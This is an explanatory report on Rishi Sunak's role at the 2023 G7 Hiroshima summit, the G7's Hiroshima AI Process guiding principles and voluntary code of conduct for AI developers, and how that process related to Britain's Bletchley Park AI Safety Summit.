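# Rishi Sunak, the 2023 G7 Hiroshima summit and the Hiroshima AI Process

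## What Sunak said and agreed to at Hiroshima in May 2023

The leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) held their 2023 summit in Hiroshima, Japan, from 19 to 21 May. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met the leaders of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States, and the European Union also took part. Ukraine and China dominated the meeting. The leaders' one new decision on artificial intelligence (AI) was to tell their ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound, video or code on request. By the end of the year those talks had produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers.

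The G7 is not an international organisation and its decisions do not legally bind its members, according to the Institute of Geoeconomics' *Why the G7 has significance as a collective economic defense mechanism*. Sunak's agreement at Hiroshima was therefore a political promise. Each government's chief negotiator, its "sherpa", works on the issues for about a year before the summit. The country in the chair, which in 2023 was Japan, proposes the agenda and drafts the communiqué, the joint statement that the leaders adopt.

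AI was on the agenda because of ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Within weeks, millions of people were using it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for AI developers to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Elon Musk was among the signatories. In early May Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field, left Google and called some of the dangers of chatbots "quite scary".

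The British government had set out its own policy on 29 March in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). Ministers proposed no new AI law at first and no new AI regulator. Existing regulators would apply five principles, each in its own field: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and a way to contest decisions and get redress. Later, "when parliamentary time allows", ministers expected to require regulators by law to have regard to the principles, unless monitoring showed that the scheme worked without such a duty. They argued that legislating too early would burden business.

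### On the plane

Sunak came to Japan almost straight from the Council of Europe summit in Reykjavik, where he had discussed AI regulation with other leaders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sunak Strikes Cautious Tone on AI in Call for G-7 Regulation* (2023). The BBC's Chris Mason recalled in *Rishi Sunak's view from the Summit* that the prime minister got back to Downing Street at two in the morning and left for Japan at nine. Nearly all of Sunak's public remarks on AI that week come from a conversation with reporters on that flight and four sentences at the closing press conference.

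On the plane, Sunak said AI could help the economy grow and improve public services if people used it safely and securely. But that had to happen "with guardrails in place, and that has been our regulatory approach", as The National quoted him in *Rishi Sunak says guardrails needed to keep AI safe*. He wanted regulation that could change as the technology did, and he said Britain would coordinate with its allies. According to UKTN's *AI needs safety ‘guardrails’, says Rishi Sunak*, he pointed to the online safety bill, then before Parliament, as proof that Britain could bring others together on technology rules, and said that the companies themselves had looked to Britain for guardrails. His official spokesman added that no country could solve the problem alone.

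Sunak did not back a pause in any of the quotations these outlets carried. Guardrails differ from a pause because developers can keep building while governments introduce them.

Several journalists interpreted Sunak's remarks as a change of mind. The National called them "a hardening in tone", and UKTN found them more cautious than his earlier statements. City A.M.'s *How Rishi Sunak is trying to strike a balance on AI regulation* went furthest, suggesting that the government was "recalibrating" away from its fairly laissez-faire white paper.

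The white paper gives little support to that reading. Its ninth paragraph described "a deliberately agile and iterative approach" and gave the speed of the technology as the reason. Sunak nearly repeated this when he told reporters that Britain had taken "a deliberately iterative approach because the technology is evolving quickly". The white paper also put safety first among its five principles and included working with international partners. City A.M. took him to be admitting that new regulations might be needed, but the government had already allowed for a legal duty on regulators, and he did not announce a bill, a new body or a timetable on the plane.

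The emphasis had changed. In April Sunak had announced a £100 million taskforce to "accelerate" British generative AI, and the white paper had "pro-innovation" in its title. By the time of the summit his spokesman was calling safety "the starting point for us". The change was not sudden, because earlier in May Sunak had already talked of balancing innovation against protection from risk. The press claim seems fair about tone but wrong about policy.

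### The opening session

The leaders discussed AI at a working lunch on Friday 19 May, during a session on the global economy. It took up a significant part of the discussion, according to Today in the Markets' *G7 calls for 'guardrails' on artificial intelligence*. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that President Joe Biden told the others about a White House meeting that month with executives from companies including Google and Microsoft, and described American work on a framework for the technology. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said afterwards that other leaders had also spoken on the subject, but did not name them. He called the talks "a good start". There is no public account of what Sunak said in the room, and the quotations from him in press reports of the session come from his remarks on the plane.

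The European Commission published the remarks of its president, Ursula von der Leyen, as *President von der Leyen at G7 Session I*. She praised AI's potential benefits and called for guardrails "reflecting our democratic values". She wanted AI systems to be "accurate, reliable, safe and non-discriminatory, regardless of their origin". MLex's *Artificial intelligence 'guard rails’ needed, EU and UK leaders agree* described her as echoing Sunak's phrase, which is consistent with his having spoken first.

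Sunak and von der Leyen both spoke of guardrails but had different plans in mind. A week earlier, members of the European Parliament had agreed on a tough draft of the AI Act, a binding law with restrictions that would reach chatbots, and von der Leyen spoke of guardrails for developing AI "in the EU". Her phrase about origin presumably meant that American and Chinese developers would have to meet the same standard as European ones. Sunak was defending a system of principles without a statute, run by existing regulators. He did not mention discrimination on the plane, though he added the word "fairly" at his closing press conference.

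### What the leaders signed

The leaders decided to start the process at that first session. The Japanese government announced the same day that ministers would discuss generative AI under the new name and report results within the year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *G7 "Need for AI Regulation... Discussing Hiroshima Process, Reporting Results This Year*. Caixin's *G-7 Leaders Agree to Set Up ‘Hiroshima Process’ to Govern AI* (2023) specified that the talks would be at cabinet level. Paragraph 38 of the G7's *Joint Statement—Group of Seven (G-7) Nations Hiroshima Leaders' Communiqué* (2023), issued on 20 May, contains the formal wording.

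That paragraph has the heading "Digital", and AI shares it with the metaverse, quantum technology, child safety online and digital trade. The leaders began by conceding that international governance of new technologies "has not necessarily kept pace". They promised to support technical standards for AI and tools for making it trustworthy. Then they turned to generative AI, where they saw a need to "immediately take stock of the opportunities and challenges", and handed out the work:

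- "Relevant ministers" were to establish the Hiroshima AI Process through a G7 working group, for discussions on generative AI by the end of 2023.
- They were to do it in cooperation with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body based in Paris, and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of governments that runs projects with outside experts.
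- Separately, the leaders encouraged the OECD to consider analysing the impact of policy developments, and GPAI to carry out practical projects.

The discussions "could include" five topics: governance; intellectual property, including copyright; transparency; foreign information manipulation, including disinformation; and the responsible use of the technology.

The leaders asked for little. In the paragraph, they called for discussions but not for principles or a code, and the topics were optional. They put no duty on any company and did not single out the most powerful models for special treatment. They included "safety" in a list of shared values, alongside fairness, accountability, privacy and protection from online abuse. The problems they named were ones people already had with chatbots and image generators in the spring of 2023, such as copied work and faked news.

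The leaders recognised that "approaches and policy instruments" for trustworthy AI "may vary across G7 members". They wanted their different systems to be interoperable, or able to work alongside one another, and did not ask for a single set of rules. This mattered a good deal for Sunak because it let Britain sign without changing its white paper. The EU could also sign without slowing its law.

AI also appears in the preamble, in the last of ten bullet points on what the leaders were "determined to work together" on, but not among the six "concrete steps" listed above them. None of the summit's nine sessions was devoted to AI. *G7 Hiroshima Summit* (2023), from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, lists five standalone statements, which dealt with Ukraine, nuclear disarmament, economic security, clean energy and food rather than AI.

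On 18 May, Sunak and the Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida, also agreed the Hiroshima Accord, a bilateral partnership on defence, trade and science. Despite its name, the accord is separate from the G7 text and is not part of the Hiroshima AI Process. In their talks, the two leaders treated AI as a matter of national competition. Nordot reported that they would seek to keep a "strategic advantage" in emerging technologies, including AI and quantum computing.

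### "A new theme of this Summit"

Sunak returned to AI at his closing press conference on 21 May. The government's text of his speech, *PM remarks at the G7 Press Conference*, runs to nearly 800 words, about 50 of them on AI. He called AI a "new theme of this Summit" and said it could bring huge benefits but had to be developed "safely, securely, and fairly". He said this would take international cooperation, which Britain was "in a natural position to lead", and then moved on to illegal migration.

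He put the passage under economic security, after Japanese investment and China. The second half of the speech, on national security, has nothing on AI. Nor did he mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the one thing that he and the other leaders had just agreed on the subject. He claimed a leading role for Britain in international cooperation without a word about the cooperation that Japan had begun two days before. ("New theme" was also a little generous, since G7 leaders had endorsed a common vision for AI at their 2018 summit in Canada.)

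Mason asked about the home secretary, Suella Braverman, and a speeding offence. Sunak replied by asking whether he had any questions about the summit.

When Sunak reported to the House of Commons the next day, he did not mention AI in his statement or answers, according to the official record reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023). One MP, Greg Clark, mentioned AI at the end of a list of technologies that Britain and Japan might manufacture together, but Sunak talked about cars in his reply. When a peer later asked about Britain's priorities for the summit, ministers listed what the country had done there on Ukraine, economic security, China, development and migration, but did not mention AI (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Cabinet Office*).

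This omission was not unique to Sunak. Kishida, the host, did not mention AI either in his closing statement as chair, which covered nuclear weapons, Ukraine, food, climate, health, China and North Korea (Kishida, 2023, *Press Conference by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio as Chair of the G7*). At the time, neither man seems to have thought AI was among the summit's main results.

### Whose idea it was

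On 9 October 2023, Kishida told an internet governance conference in Kyoto, "I proposed the creation of the Hiroshima AI Process", and added that the other leaders had agreed to it (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Internet Governance Forum 2023*, 2023). His account is consistent with the other evidence, though a politician's description of his own initiative deserves some caution. As chair, Japan was responsible for proposing the agenda and drafting the communiqué.

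Evidence of a specific British contribution is lacking. The closest thing is a ministerial answer to a question about G7 talks on AI, in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. The government said that a British minister had attended the meeting of G7 digital ministers in Japan on 29 and 30 April, and that Britain had agreed to their declaration, with its action plan on interoperability. It also described "active engagement" but mentioned no British proposal, although it was answering a question about its own role and had every reason to mention one if there was one.

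British officials may still have shaped the wording in private, where sherpas do most of their work. The sentence that let national approaches vary certainly suited the British government, but it suited the American and Japanese governments at least as well. No published record links it to a British draft.

### Extinction and existential risk

In his published remarks on the plane and at the Hiroshima press conference, Sunak talked about safety, security, fairness and guardrails. He did not mention extinction, existential risk or loss of human control, though he later became known for taking the most extreme warnings about AI seriously. The official text of the press conference covers only his prepared remarks, so he may have raised these risks in answer to a reporter, but no report of this has surfaced. The communiqué's AI paragraph does not mention them either.

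The language changed within days. On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in London, and their joint statement, published by the UK government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), listed existential threats among the risks they had discussed. By October, ahead of his own summit at Bletchley Park, he was pressing other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", according to *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023).

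## What the G7 principles and code of conduct ask of AI developers

In May 2023 the G7 leaders had asked only for discussions, but by the end of October their governments had published two texts for AI developers. The Hiroshima Process Guiding Principles list 11 things developers should do, and the Code of Conduct spells out each one in more detail. Both cover "advanced AI systems", the G7's term for the most advanced foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many uses) and generative AI.

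### From a questionnaire to a code

The work began with a questionnaire in which G7 members told the OECD what they hoped for and feared from generative AI. The OECD published their answers, which reflect the first half of the year, in September in *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). In remarks that openparliament.ca (2023) dates to 25 October, Canada's privacy commissioner told MPs that disinformation was the members' top concern and privacy their third. In other evidence on openparliament.ca, the commissioner also placed copyright in the top three, then mentioned bias and discrimination.

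The G7 digital and technology ministers met online on 7 September 2023 and endorsed the OECD's report. They also agreed to write guiding principles for everyone who builds or uses AI and a code of conduct for developers, and to run joint projects, for example on detecting AI-generated disinformation. They called the code "one of the most urgent priorities for global society" and published a draft list of ten one-line principles.

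The G7 leaders issued their own statement on 30 October, with the 11 Guiding Principles and the Code attached (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process*, 2023). They called on developers to commit to applying the Code and told ministers to finish a wider policy framework by the end of the year. They also looked forward to Sunak's AI Safety Summit, which opened two days later.

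The differences between the September draft and the final Code give some idea of the negotiation. The ministers' draft asked developers to "endeavor" to find weaknesses after release, and the leaders dropped that word. They also added incident reporting. But the governments softened other lines, so developers need only mark AI-made content where this is "technically feasible" and adopt technical standards "where appropriate". The eleventh principle, on personal data and intellectual property, was new and covers two of the governments' top three worries from the OECD survey.

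Ministers endorsed the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework on 1 December, according to Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. The framework mostly gathers the earlier work under one title. *The Gender Code* (Cupać, 2025) lists its four parts: the analysis of risks and opportunities, the Guiding Principles for all AI actors, the Code, and the joint projects. The main change was that ministers extended the 11 principles, where relevant, to organisations and people who deploy or use advanced AI. They also added a twelfth principle on using it responsibly, but the Code remained a text for developers.

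### Testing before release and monitoring afterwards

The first and longest of the 11 actions in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is to look for risks and reduce them throughout a system's life. Developers should test their systems in secure environments at several points, particularly before release, using both their own staff and independent outsiders. One suggested method is red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to see how it fails. Developers should also keep records of their datasets, processes and decisions so that people can trace how the system was built.

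Testers should pay attention, "as appropriate", to seven kinds of danger:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for example if a system makes them easier to design or acquire;
- cyberattack, including the discovery and exploitation of software flaws (the G7 notes that the same abilities can help defenders);
- harm to health or safety, including through control of physical systems or interference with critical infrastructure;
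- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- harm to individuals and communities, such as discrimination or breaches of privacy law;
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation;
- a chain reaction from one event that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community".

The G7's stated concerns have changed considerably since the summer. Weapons, which the ministers had not mentioned in September, now come first on the list, and disinformation, the governments' chief worry in the OECD survey, is in the sixth entry. The G7 does not present the list as a ranking, so the order may not matter much. The new entries do matter, because the May communiqué gave developers no reason to test whether a chatbot would help someone with nerve agents.

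The Code does not mention extinction or loss of human control, although Sunak's May statement with AI company heads had mentioned existential threats. The entry on self-copying models comes closest, since people might struggle to shut down a model that can copy itself, but the G7 does not make that argument.

Under Action 2, developers should watch for misuse, incidents and new weaknesses after release, and deal with what they find. The G7 encourages them to let outsiders report problems, perhaps for a reward, and to keep records of reported incidents.

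### Reporting, management and security

Under Action 3, developers should publish a transparency report for every "significant" new release. It should cover the safety evaluations they ran, what the system can and cannot do, its effects on safety and society, and the results of red-teaming. They should keep the reports up to date and clear enough for users to understand.

Under Action 4, developers should share information with one another and with governments, civil society and academics. This includes evaluation reports and information on dangerous capabilities and attempts by others to get round a system's safeguards. Developers may protect their intellectual property when they share, so a company could cite this as a reason to withhold information.

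Under Action 5, developers should adopt risk management policies, disclose them, update them regularly and train their staff to follow them. Under Action 6, they should protect their systems against hackers, physical intrusion and disloyal employees. The G7 pays particular attention to model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model. Developers should store weights in a secure environment and limit who has access.

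### Marking, research and data

Action 7 is meant to help people identify AI-made content. Where they can, developers should attach information on the content's origin, naming the service or model but not necessarily the user. They should also try to offer tools, such as watermarks, that let people check whether an image or text came from their system. The G7 also encourages labels so that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) found that generated content was the only issue it identified in the Code that was missing from earlier agreements, such as the OECD's 2019 AI principles.

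The remaining actions are looser. Developers should prioritise research on reducing risks (Action 8) and systems that address the climate crisis, global health and education (Action 9), and should help to develop technical standards (Action 10). It would be hard to show that a company had failed at Action 9.

In Action 11, the G7 encourages developers to manage the quality of their training data, to stop systems from divulging confidential information, and to respect privacy and copyright. The action does not settle whether a company may train a model on copyrighted books without permission. According to *Who Owns the Knowledge?* (2025), the G7 framework defers to existing copyright law and creates no new protection.

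A developer could follow Action 11 in both Japan and the EU but treat the same book differently, because their copyright rules differ. Malgieri and Kamath (2023), in *Generative AI*, a report for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, noted that Japanese copyright law shielded providers of foundation models from claims. In the EU, negotiators were considering whether the AI Act should call on providers to respect rights holders who had opted out.

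### A company with a new model

A company training a language model must first decide whether the Code applies, because the G7 addresses "the most advanced AI systems" without defining them or giving a numerical threshold. By contrast, the transparency requirements in President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the same day as the Code, covered certain models trained with more than 10^26 calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).

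The company decides that the code covers its model. During training, it keeps records, secures the model's weights and tests the model at several checkpoints. It chooses the number of checkpoints, the tests, the outside testers and how much of the system those testers see.

If the testers find that the model gives a novice some useful help with a dangerous pathogen, the company should reduce the risk under Action 1, perhaps by training the model to refuse such requests. The Code doesn't define how much reduction is enough, so the company decides. The strictest sentence in the Code is in the introduction rather than among the 11 actions: organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". If the company considers the remaining risk less than substantial, it can go ahead without outside approval.

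When it releases the model, the company publishes a transparency report with its red-teaming results, discloses its risk policies, and marks the model's output if it has a workable method. If it later releases an improved version, it must decide whether that release is "significant" enough to require another report.

If a user finds a way round the safeguards a month after launch, the Code says the company should record the problem, fix it and share what it has learned, including with public authorities "as appropriate". The Code sets no deadline for these steps. The phrase "where appropriate" alone appears seven times in the Code, and in practice the developer decides what is appropriate.

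### What "voluntary" means

The G7 describes the Code as "voluntary guidance". Companies do not have to sign anything, no regulator checks their conduct against the text, and there is no penalty for ignoring it. The wording is a little confused on this point, because organisations "commit" to do something in several places, but the Code has no list of organisations that have made the commitment. The G7 says that companies, universities, public bodies and civil society groups "may endorse" the Code.

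*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) states that companies had not joined the G7 Code in the way that they had joined voluntary national commitments of the same year. It reports that fifteen companies signed commitments with the White House in July and September 2023, and that 22 organisations had endorsed Canada's code for generative AI by February 2024.

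The G7 promised to develop ways of monitoring what companies did. A voluntary reporting scheme followed in February 2025, according to the *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Developers "should also comply with applicable legal frameworks", which already bind them.

The Code also lets each jurisdiction apply it in its own way while governments develop "more enduring and/or detailed" rules. In September the ministers had said the approaches could range from legal frameworks to voluntary commitments, or combine them. The EU could put similar duties into a binding law, and Sunak's government could leave the matter to existing regulators, as it had planned in its white paper.

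### Whose text it was

Malgieri and Kamath wrote that the principles and the Code were "based on EU and US drafts". In a table of national approaches, they described the EU's as prescriptive and risk-based, and the American one as voluntary and industry-led, with rules for government purchasing and protection of civil rights. Japan, which chaired the G7, also preferred a voluntary approach and had no plans for a statute on generative AI. Britain has no row in the table and appears only as the leader of the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on AI risks from Sunak's summit.

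American influence is easy to see in the Code's wording. In the White House commitments, companies promised to report "significant limitations in performance that have implications for the domains of appropriate use", and Action 3 of the Code uses the same words. The next items in both texts, on effects on society and the results of adversarial testing, are also similar. The G7 added evaluations of risks to human rights, which may be a European contribution, though Canada or Japan could equally have asked for it.

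The forum also suited the United States. *Securing the Future of GenAI* reports that Washington has historically favoured working through the G7, the OECD and GPAI because it stresses cooperation with like-minded democracies. No public account of the drafting appears to set out a separate British position.

### Fast, but hard to check

The best argument for the Code is that the governments were able to agree on it. CSIS's *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, described G7 approaches ranging from strict, comprehensive laws to guidelines for single sectors. A binding text would have forced some members to change their approach. Because the Code was voluntary, the governments went from the communiqué to a finished text in just over five months, while the EU's negotiators did not settle the AI Act until December.

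Some developers supported the Code. *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, by the American start-up Inflection AI, argued that it would extend the White House commitments beyond the United States and harmonise standards. Inflection had signed those commitments in July, so it had already largely promised what the Code asked.

Critics usually say the wording is too general for anyone to check. On bias, for instance, the Code mentions harm to "individuals and communities" but gives little idea of which ones, and Cupać found that neither the Code nor the Guiding Principles explicitly mentioned gender.

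Bommasani and colleagues tested the reporting requirements more systematically in early 2024. They started from 100 specific facts that a developer could disclose about a model, such as its data sources, its energy use or how often users broke the rules. They counted how many matched a requirement in each of six government policies as of 1 February 2024.

| Policy | Type | How the model was built | The model itself | Its use and effects | Total of 100 |
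|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (as negotiated) | Binding | 9 | 13 | 8 | 30 |
| US AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (a bill) | Binding | 10 | 7 | 3 | 20 |
| G7 Code of Conduct | Voluntary | 0 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Canada's code of conduct | Voluntary | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| White House commitments | Voluntary | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| US executive order | Binding | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The G7 Code did better than the other two voluntary texts and the executive order, which was binding but required companies to report only to the government. But the Code scored zero on the data, labour and computing power behind a model. By this count, a company could meet every reporting requirement in the Code without disclosing anything about them.

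The comparison has limits. Bommasani and colleagues measured the other policies against a reporting format they were proposing themselves. They looked only at disclosure, so the Code got no credit for its provisions on testing or security, and a low score does not show that companies were behaving badly.

Their more serious complaint was that none of the six policies had standards for how developers should report evaluations. Even a text with a high score could have this flaw. When Google compared its Gemini model with OpenAI's GPT-4 on a widely used test, it prompted the two models in different ways, which made the scores hard to compare. A company could publish the same kind of comparison in its transparency report and still follow the Code.

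## Sunak's own summit: partner or rival to the G7 process

While officials from the G7 countries were writing the Code of Conduct, Sunak was organising his own AI summit. It took place at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre north of London, on 1 and 2 November 2023, two days after the G7 leaders published their texts. Britain took part in both efforts, so Sunak was not challenging the Hiroshima process from outside. But he had said in Hiroshima that Britain was in a natural position to lead, although Japan was already leading the G7 process.

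### From Downing Street to Washington

On 24 May, three days after the G7 summit closed, Sunak and his technology secretary, Chloe Smith, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to their joint statement, published by the UK government, they discussed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to existential threats. Sunak described AI safety as increasingly an international endeavour, "as agreed at the G7", with Britain "well placed to lead the international discussion". The G7 leaders had roughly agreed that AI safety needed international work, but not that Britain was well placed to lead it.

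The company heads also promised to work with Sunak's generative AI taskforce, whose remit by then also included developing approaches to AI safety that could inform international ones.

Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, while visiting Biden in Washington. The UK Government's announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, mentions a warning from dozens of experts the week before that AI could endanger humanity in similar ways to pandemics or nuclear weapons. Ministers said the summit would build on recent discussions at the G7, the OECD and GPAI, and that Sunak had talked to every G7 member about the issue. British officials said that month that it would run alongside the G7 talks and not compete with them. But the announcement does not name the Hiroshima AI Process, and much of it is about why Britain should be the host. One reason given was that leaving the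 EU let Britain act faster.

Five days later Sunak went further, planning to tell technology leaders in London that he wanted Britain to be the intellectual and "geographical home" of AI regulation, and presenting the country as a possible seat for a global regulator, according to Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023).

Of Sunak's ideas that year, a single AI regulator was the most likely to conflict with the Hiroshima process. The G7 leaders had just accepted that their approaches to AI would vary, and a single regulator could have undermined that, depending on its powers. The idea came to nothing at Bletchley. Africanews (2023) noted that the British government had reportedly scaled it back by the time the summit opened because others showed little enthusiasm. Michelle Donelan, who had replaced Smith as technology secretary, told AFP that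 the summit "isn't designed to produce a blueprint for global legislation" (The Jordan Times' *Political and tech leaders tackle AI safety at inaugural summit* (2023)).

### How the two efforts differed

The British government built its summit around "frontier AI", its term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable then available.

| | Hiroshima AI Process | Bletchley summit |
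|---|---|---|
| Members | The G7 countries and the EU | 28 countries, including China and the whole G7, and the EU |
| Subject | Advanced AI systems, with risks from copied work to weapons | Frontier AI safety, mainly misuse and loss of control |
| Product | Guiding Principles and a voluntary Code of Conduct for developers | A declaration by governments, a plan for governments to test models, a scientific report and a British safety institute |
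| Host | Japan in 2023, Italy in 2024 | Britain in 2023, then South Korea and France |

The clearest difference between the two forums was membership. British officials justified a separate forum partly by saying that the existing talks were for advanced economies, according to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*. Nine countries at Bletchley belonged to none of the G7, the OECD and GPAI: China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. The G7 could not have got China's agreement to anything in 2023, because China was not a member and was one of the main topics of the Hiroshima summit.

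The British government proposed a division of labour between its summit and existing international efforts. In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants, officials said they would concentrate on misuse, such as AI helping someone carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack, and on loss of control over systems that people had meant to share their values. They thought misinformation, bias and mass automation were "best addressed by the existing international processes", and they named the Hiroshima AI Process among the efforts already dealing with other harms. They wanted the summit to be "complementary and not duplicative".

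By the end of October that division no longer matched the G7's work, because the Code also covered weapons and cyberattacks. Two weeks after the Bletchley talks, Daniela Kluckert, a junior minister at Germany's digital ministry, told a parliamentary committee that the discussion there had been much broader than the British focus on the gravest risks (Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023)). Participants also talked about elections, bias and inequality. Each forum covered much of the other's subject, though only Bletchley dealt directly with loss of control.

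The products overlapped less. The Code is for companies. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments jointly recognised the risks of frontier AI and promised to build a shared scientific understanding of them. The Declaration placed a particularly strong responsibility for safety on developers but did not give companies a list of actions to follow. Britain did publish its own paper on what frontier developers could do, *Emerging Processes*, on 27 October, three days before the G7 leaders issued the Code. Seven companies published their safety policies on the same day as the British paper.

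On the second day at Bletchley, companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, and governments agreed to take part in testing before release. In a session statement published by the UK Government, governments accepted an "increasing role" in seeing that such evaluations took place for models developed in their own countries. The arrangement was voluntary, and no law required a company to hand over a model. Still, it went further than the G7 Code, which lets developers choose their own outside testers and made no provision for a government laboratory. Such a laboratory can find problems that a company would prefer not to look for.

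China was not part of that agreement, according to the available accounts. AFP reported that Britain had not invited China to the more sensitive sessions on the second day, and a German MP told the same committee that China had apparently not signed the statement on testing. The group behind Bletchley's most practical result therefore closely resembled the G7 and its partners.

### Who came

Apart from Sunak, Giorgia Meloni of Italy was the only national leader from the G7 to attend in person, according to Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023). Von der Leyen came for the EU. Biden sent his vice-president, Kamala Harris, and his commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The French economy minister, Bruno Le Maire, came in place of President Emmanuel Macron, and the German vice-chancellor, Robert Habeck, in place of Chancellor Olaf Scholz.

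Kishida took part online from Tokyo on the second day (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Japan sent a parliamentary vice-minister, Takuo Komori, to the ministerial meeting.

Accounts conflict on whether Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, attended. The Japan Times (2023) listed him among the attendees, but Bloomberg's *Sunak’s AI Guest List Risks Falling Short as Leaders Hold Back* (2023) had reported in October that he would skip the summit, and Bloomberg's later count did not include a second visiting G7 leader. If Trudeau took part, he did so remotely. Canada's innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, spent two days at Bletchley (Government of Canada's *Canada helps shape global dialogue on the responsible and safe use* (2023)).

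The absences hurt Sunak. Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg beforehand that the event was about Sunak "appearing as a world leader", so it mattered who attended. But the absences are weak evidence that anyone preferred the Hiroshima process. Bloomberg did not connect any of them with it, and every G7 government sent someone. Macron's government had also agreed to host the next full summit, which it would be unlikely to do if it saw the event as a rival to the G7 process.

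### Signs of cooperation

The G7 leaders, including Sunak, welcomed the British summit as a courtesy in one sentence of their October statement.

The British summary of the summit is better evidence because it gives the G7 texts a specific role. In the UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), Britain and other countries welcomed the Guiding Principles and the Code. Participants expected the two texts to "establish a baseline for developers at the forefront of AI" and wanted to build on them. Britain could have promoted its own *Emerging Processes* paper as the standard, but the summary calls that paper a "detailed precedent" and uses "baseline" for the G7 texts. However, the passage comes on the ninth of ten pages, in a long section that also praises the UN, several standards bodies and the African Union.

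Sunak mentioned Hiroshima once in his closing speech, when he said the agreement on testing was "building on the G7 Hiroshima process and the Global Partnership on AI" (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). He had not mentioned the process when he closed his visit to Hiroshima in May.

Kishida used the British summit to promote the Japanese project. The Japan Times reported that he told the other leaders about the G7 statement and said a comprehensive policy framework would follow by the end of the year. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in *「広島ＡＩプロセスに関するＧ７首脳声明」の発出* (2023), counted his appearance as part of their outreach for the Hiroshima process. The G7 had little reach beyond its own members, and the summit's guest list included Indonesia, Kenya and Brazil. According to the Government of Japan's *Hiroshima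 AI Process* (2024), Kishida also wanted to work closely with efforts like Sunak's on rules that would benefit the whole international community.

Officials also worked on G7 matters on the sidelines. Komori discussed the next steps for the Hiroshima process in meetings that included Donelan and the British AI minister, Viscount Camrose (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, KOMORI Takuo’s Participation* (2023)). In the main sessions, he talked about a Japanese translation app. Benjamin Brake, a senior official at the German digital ministry, told the Bundestag committee that the bilateral talks at Bletchley, including those on the newly published Code, had been especially valuable. Meloni, who was about to take over the G7 chair, told Sunak at the summit that AI would be a central theme of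 her presidency (Italian Government's *President Meloni meets with Prime Minister Sunak at AI Safety Summit* (2023)).

### The crowded week

The first reason to see Sunak's summit as a rival to the G7 process is its timing. On Monday 30 October the G7 leaders published the Code and Biden signed an executive order on AI, so the week's most detailed texts on AI were already out when Sunak's guests arrived on Wednesday.

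The G7's own schedule can explain the timing. The process had an end-of-year deadline, and Kishida said on 9 October that officials were preparing the principles and the Code for an online leaders' meeting that autumn, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan. They may have hurried to finish before Bletchley, but no public account explains why they chose that Monday. Even if they meant to upstage Sunak, he had agreed to it. The order of events also helped him, because delegates could refer to a finished code without having to negotiate one with China.

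Sunak's claims for his summit are harder to reconcile with partnership. He called the Declaration "the first ever international statement about the nature of all those risks", though three days earlier he had joined the rest of the G7 in publishing the Code, which contains its own list of dangers. His claim is defensible, since the Code is guidance for companies and came from a much smaller group, but listeners would not have known from it that the G7 had done anything similar. The Japanese government later made a similarly bold claim, describing the G7 framework as the world's first of its kind.

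The Guardian described powers jostling for position. Its columnist Rafael Behr thought Sunak's plans were compatible with the G7 process but risked looking superfluous. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) recalled that critics in June had said Britain was adding another process to a crowded field. Table.Media (2023) asked in an editorial what the British could accomplish that the UN, the G7, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the EU had not already started.

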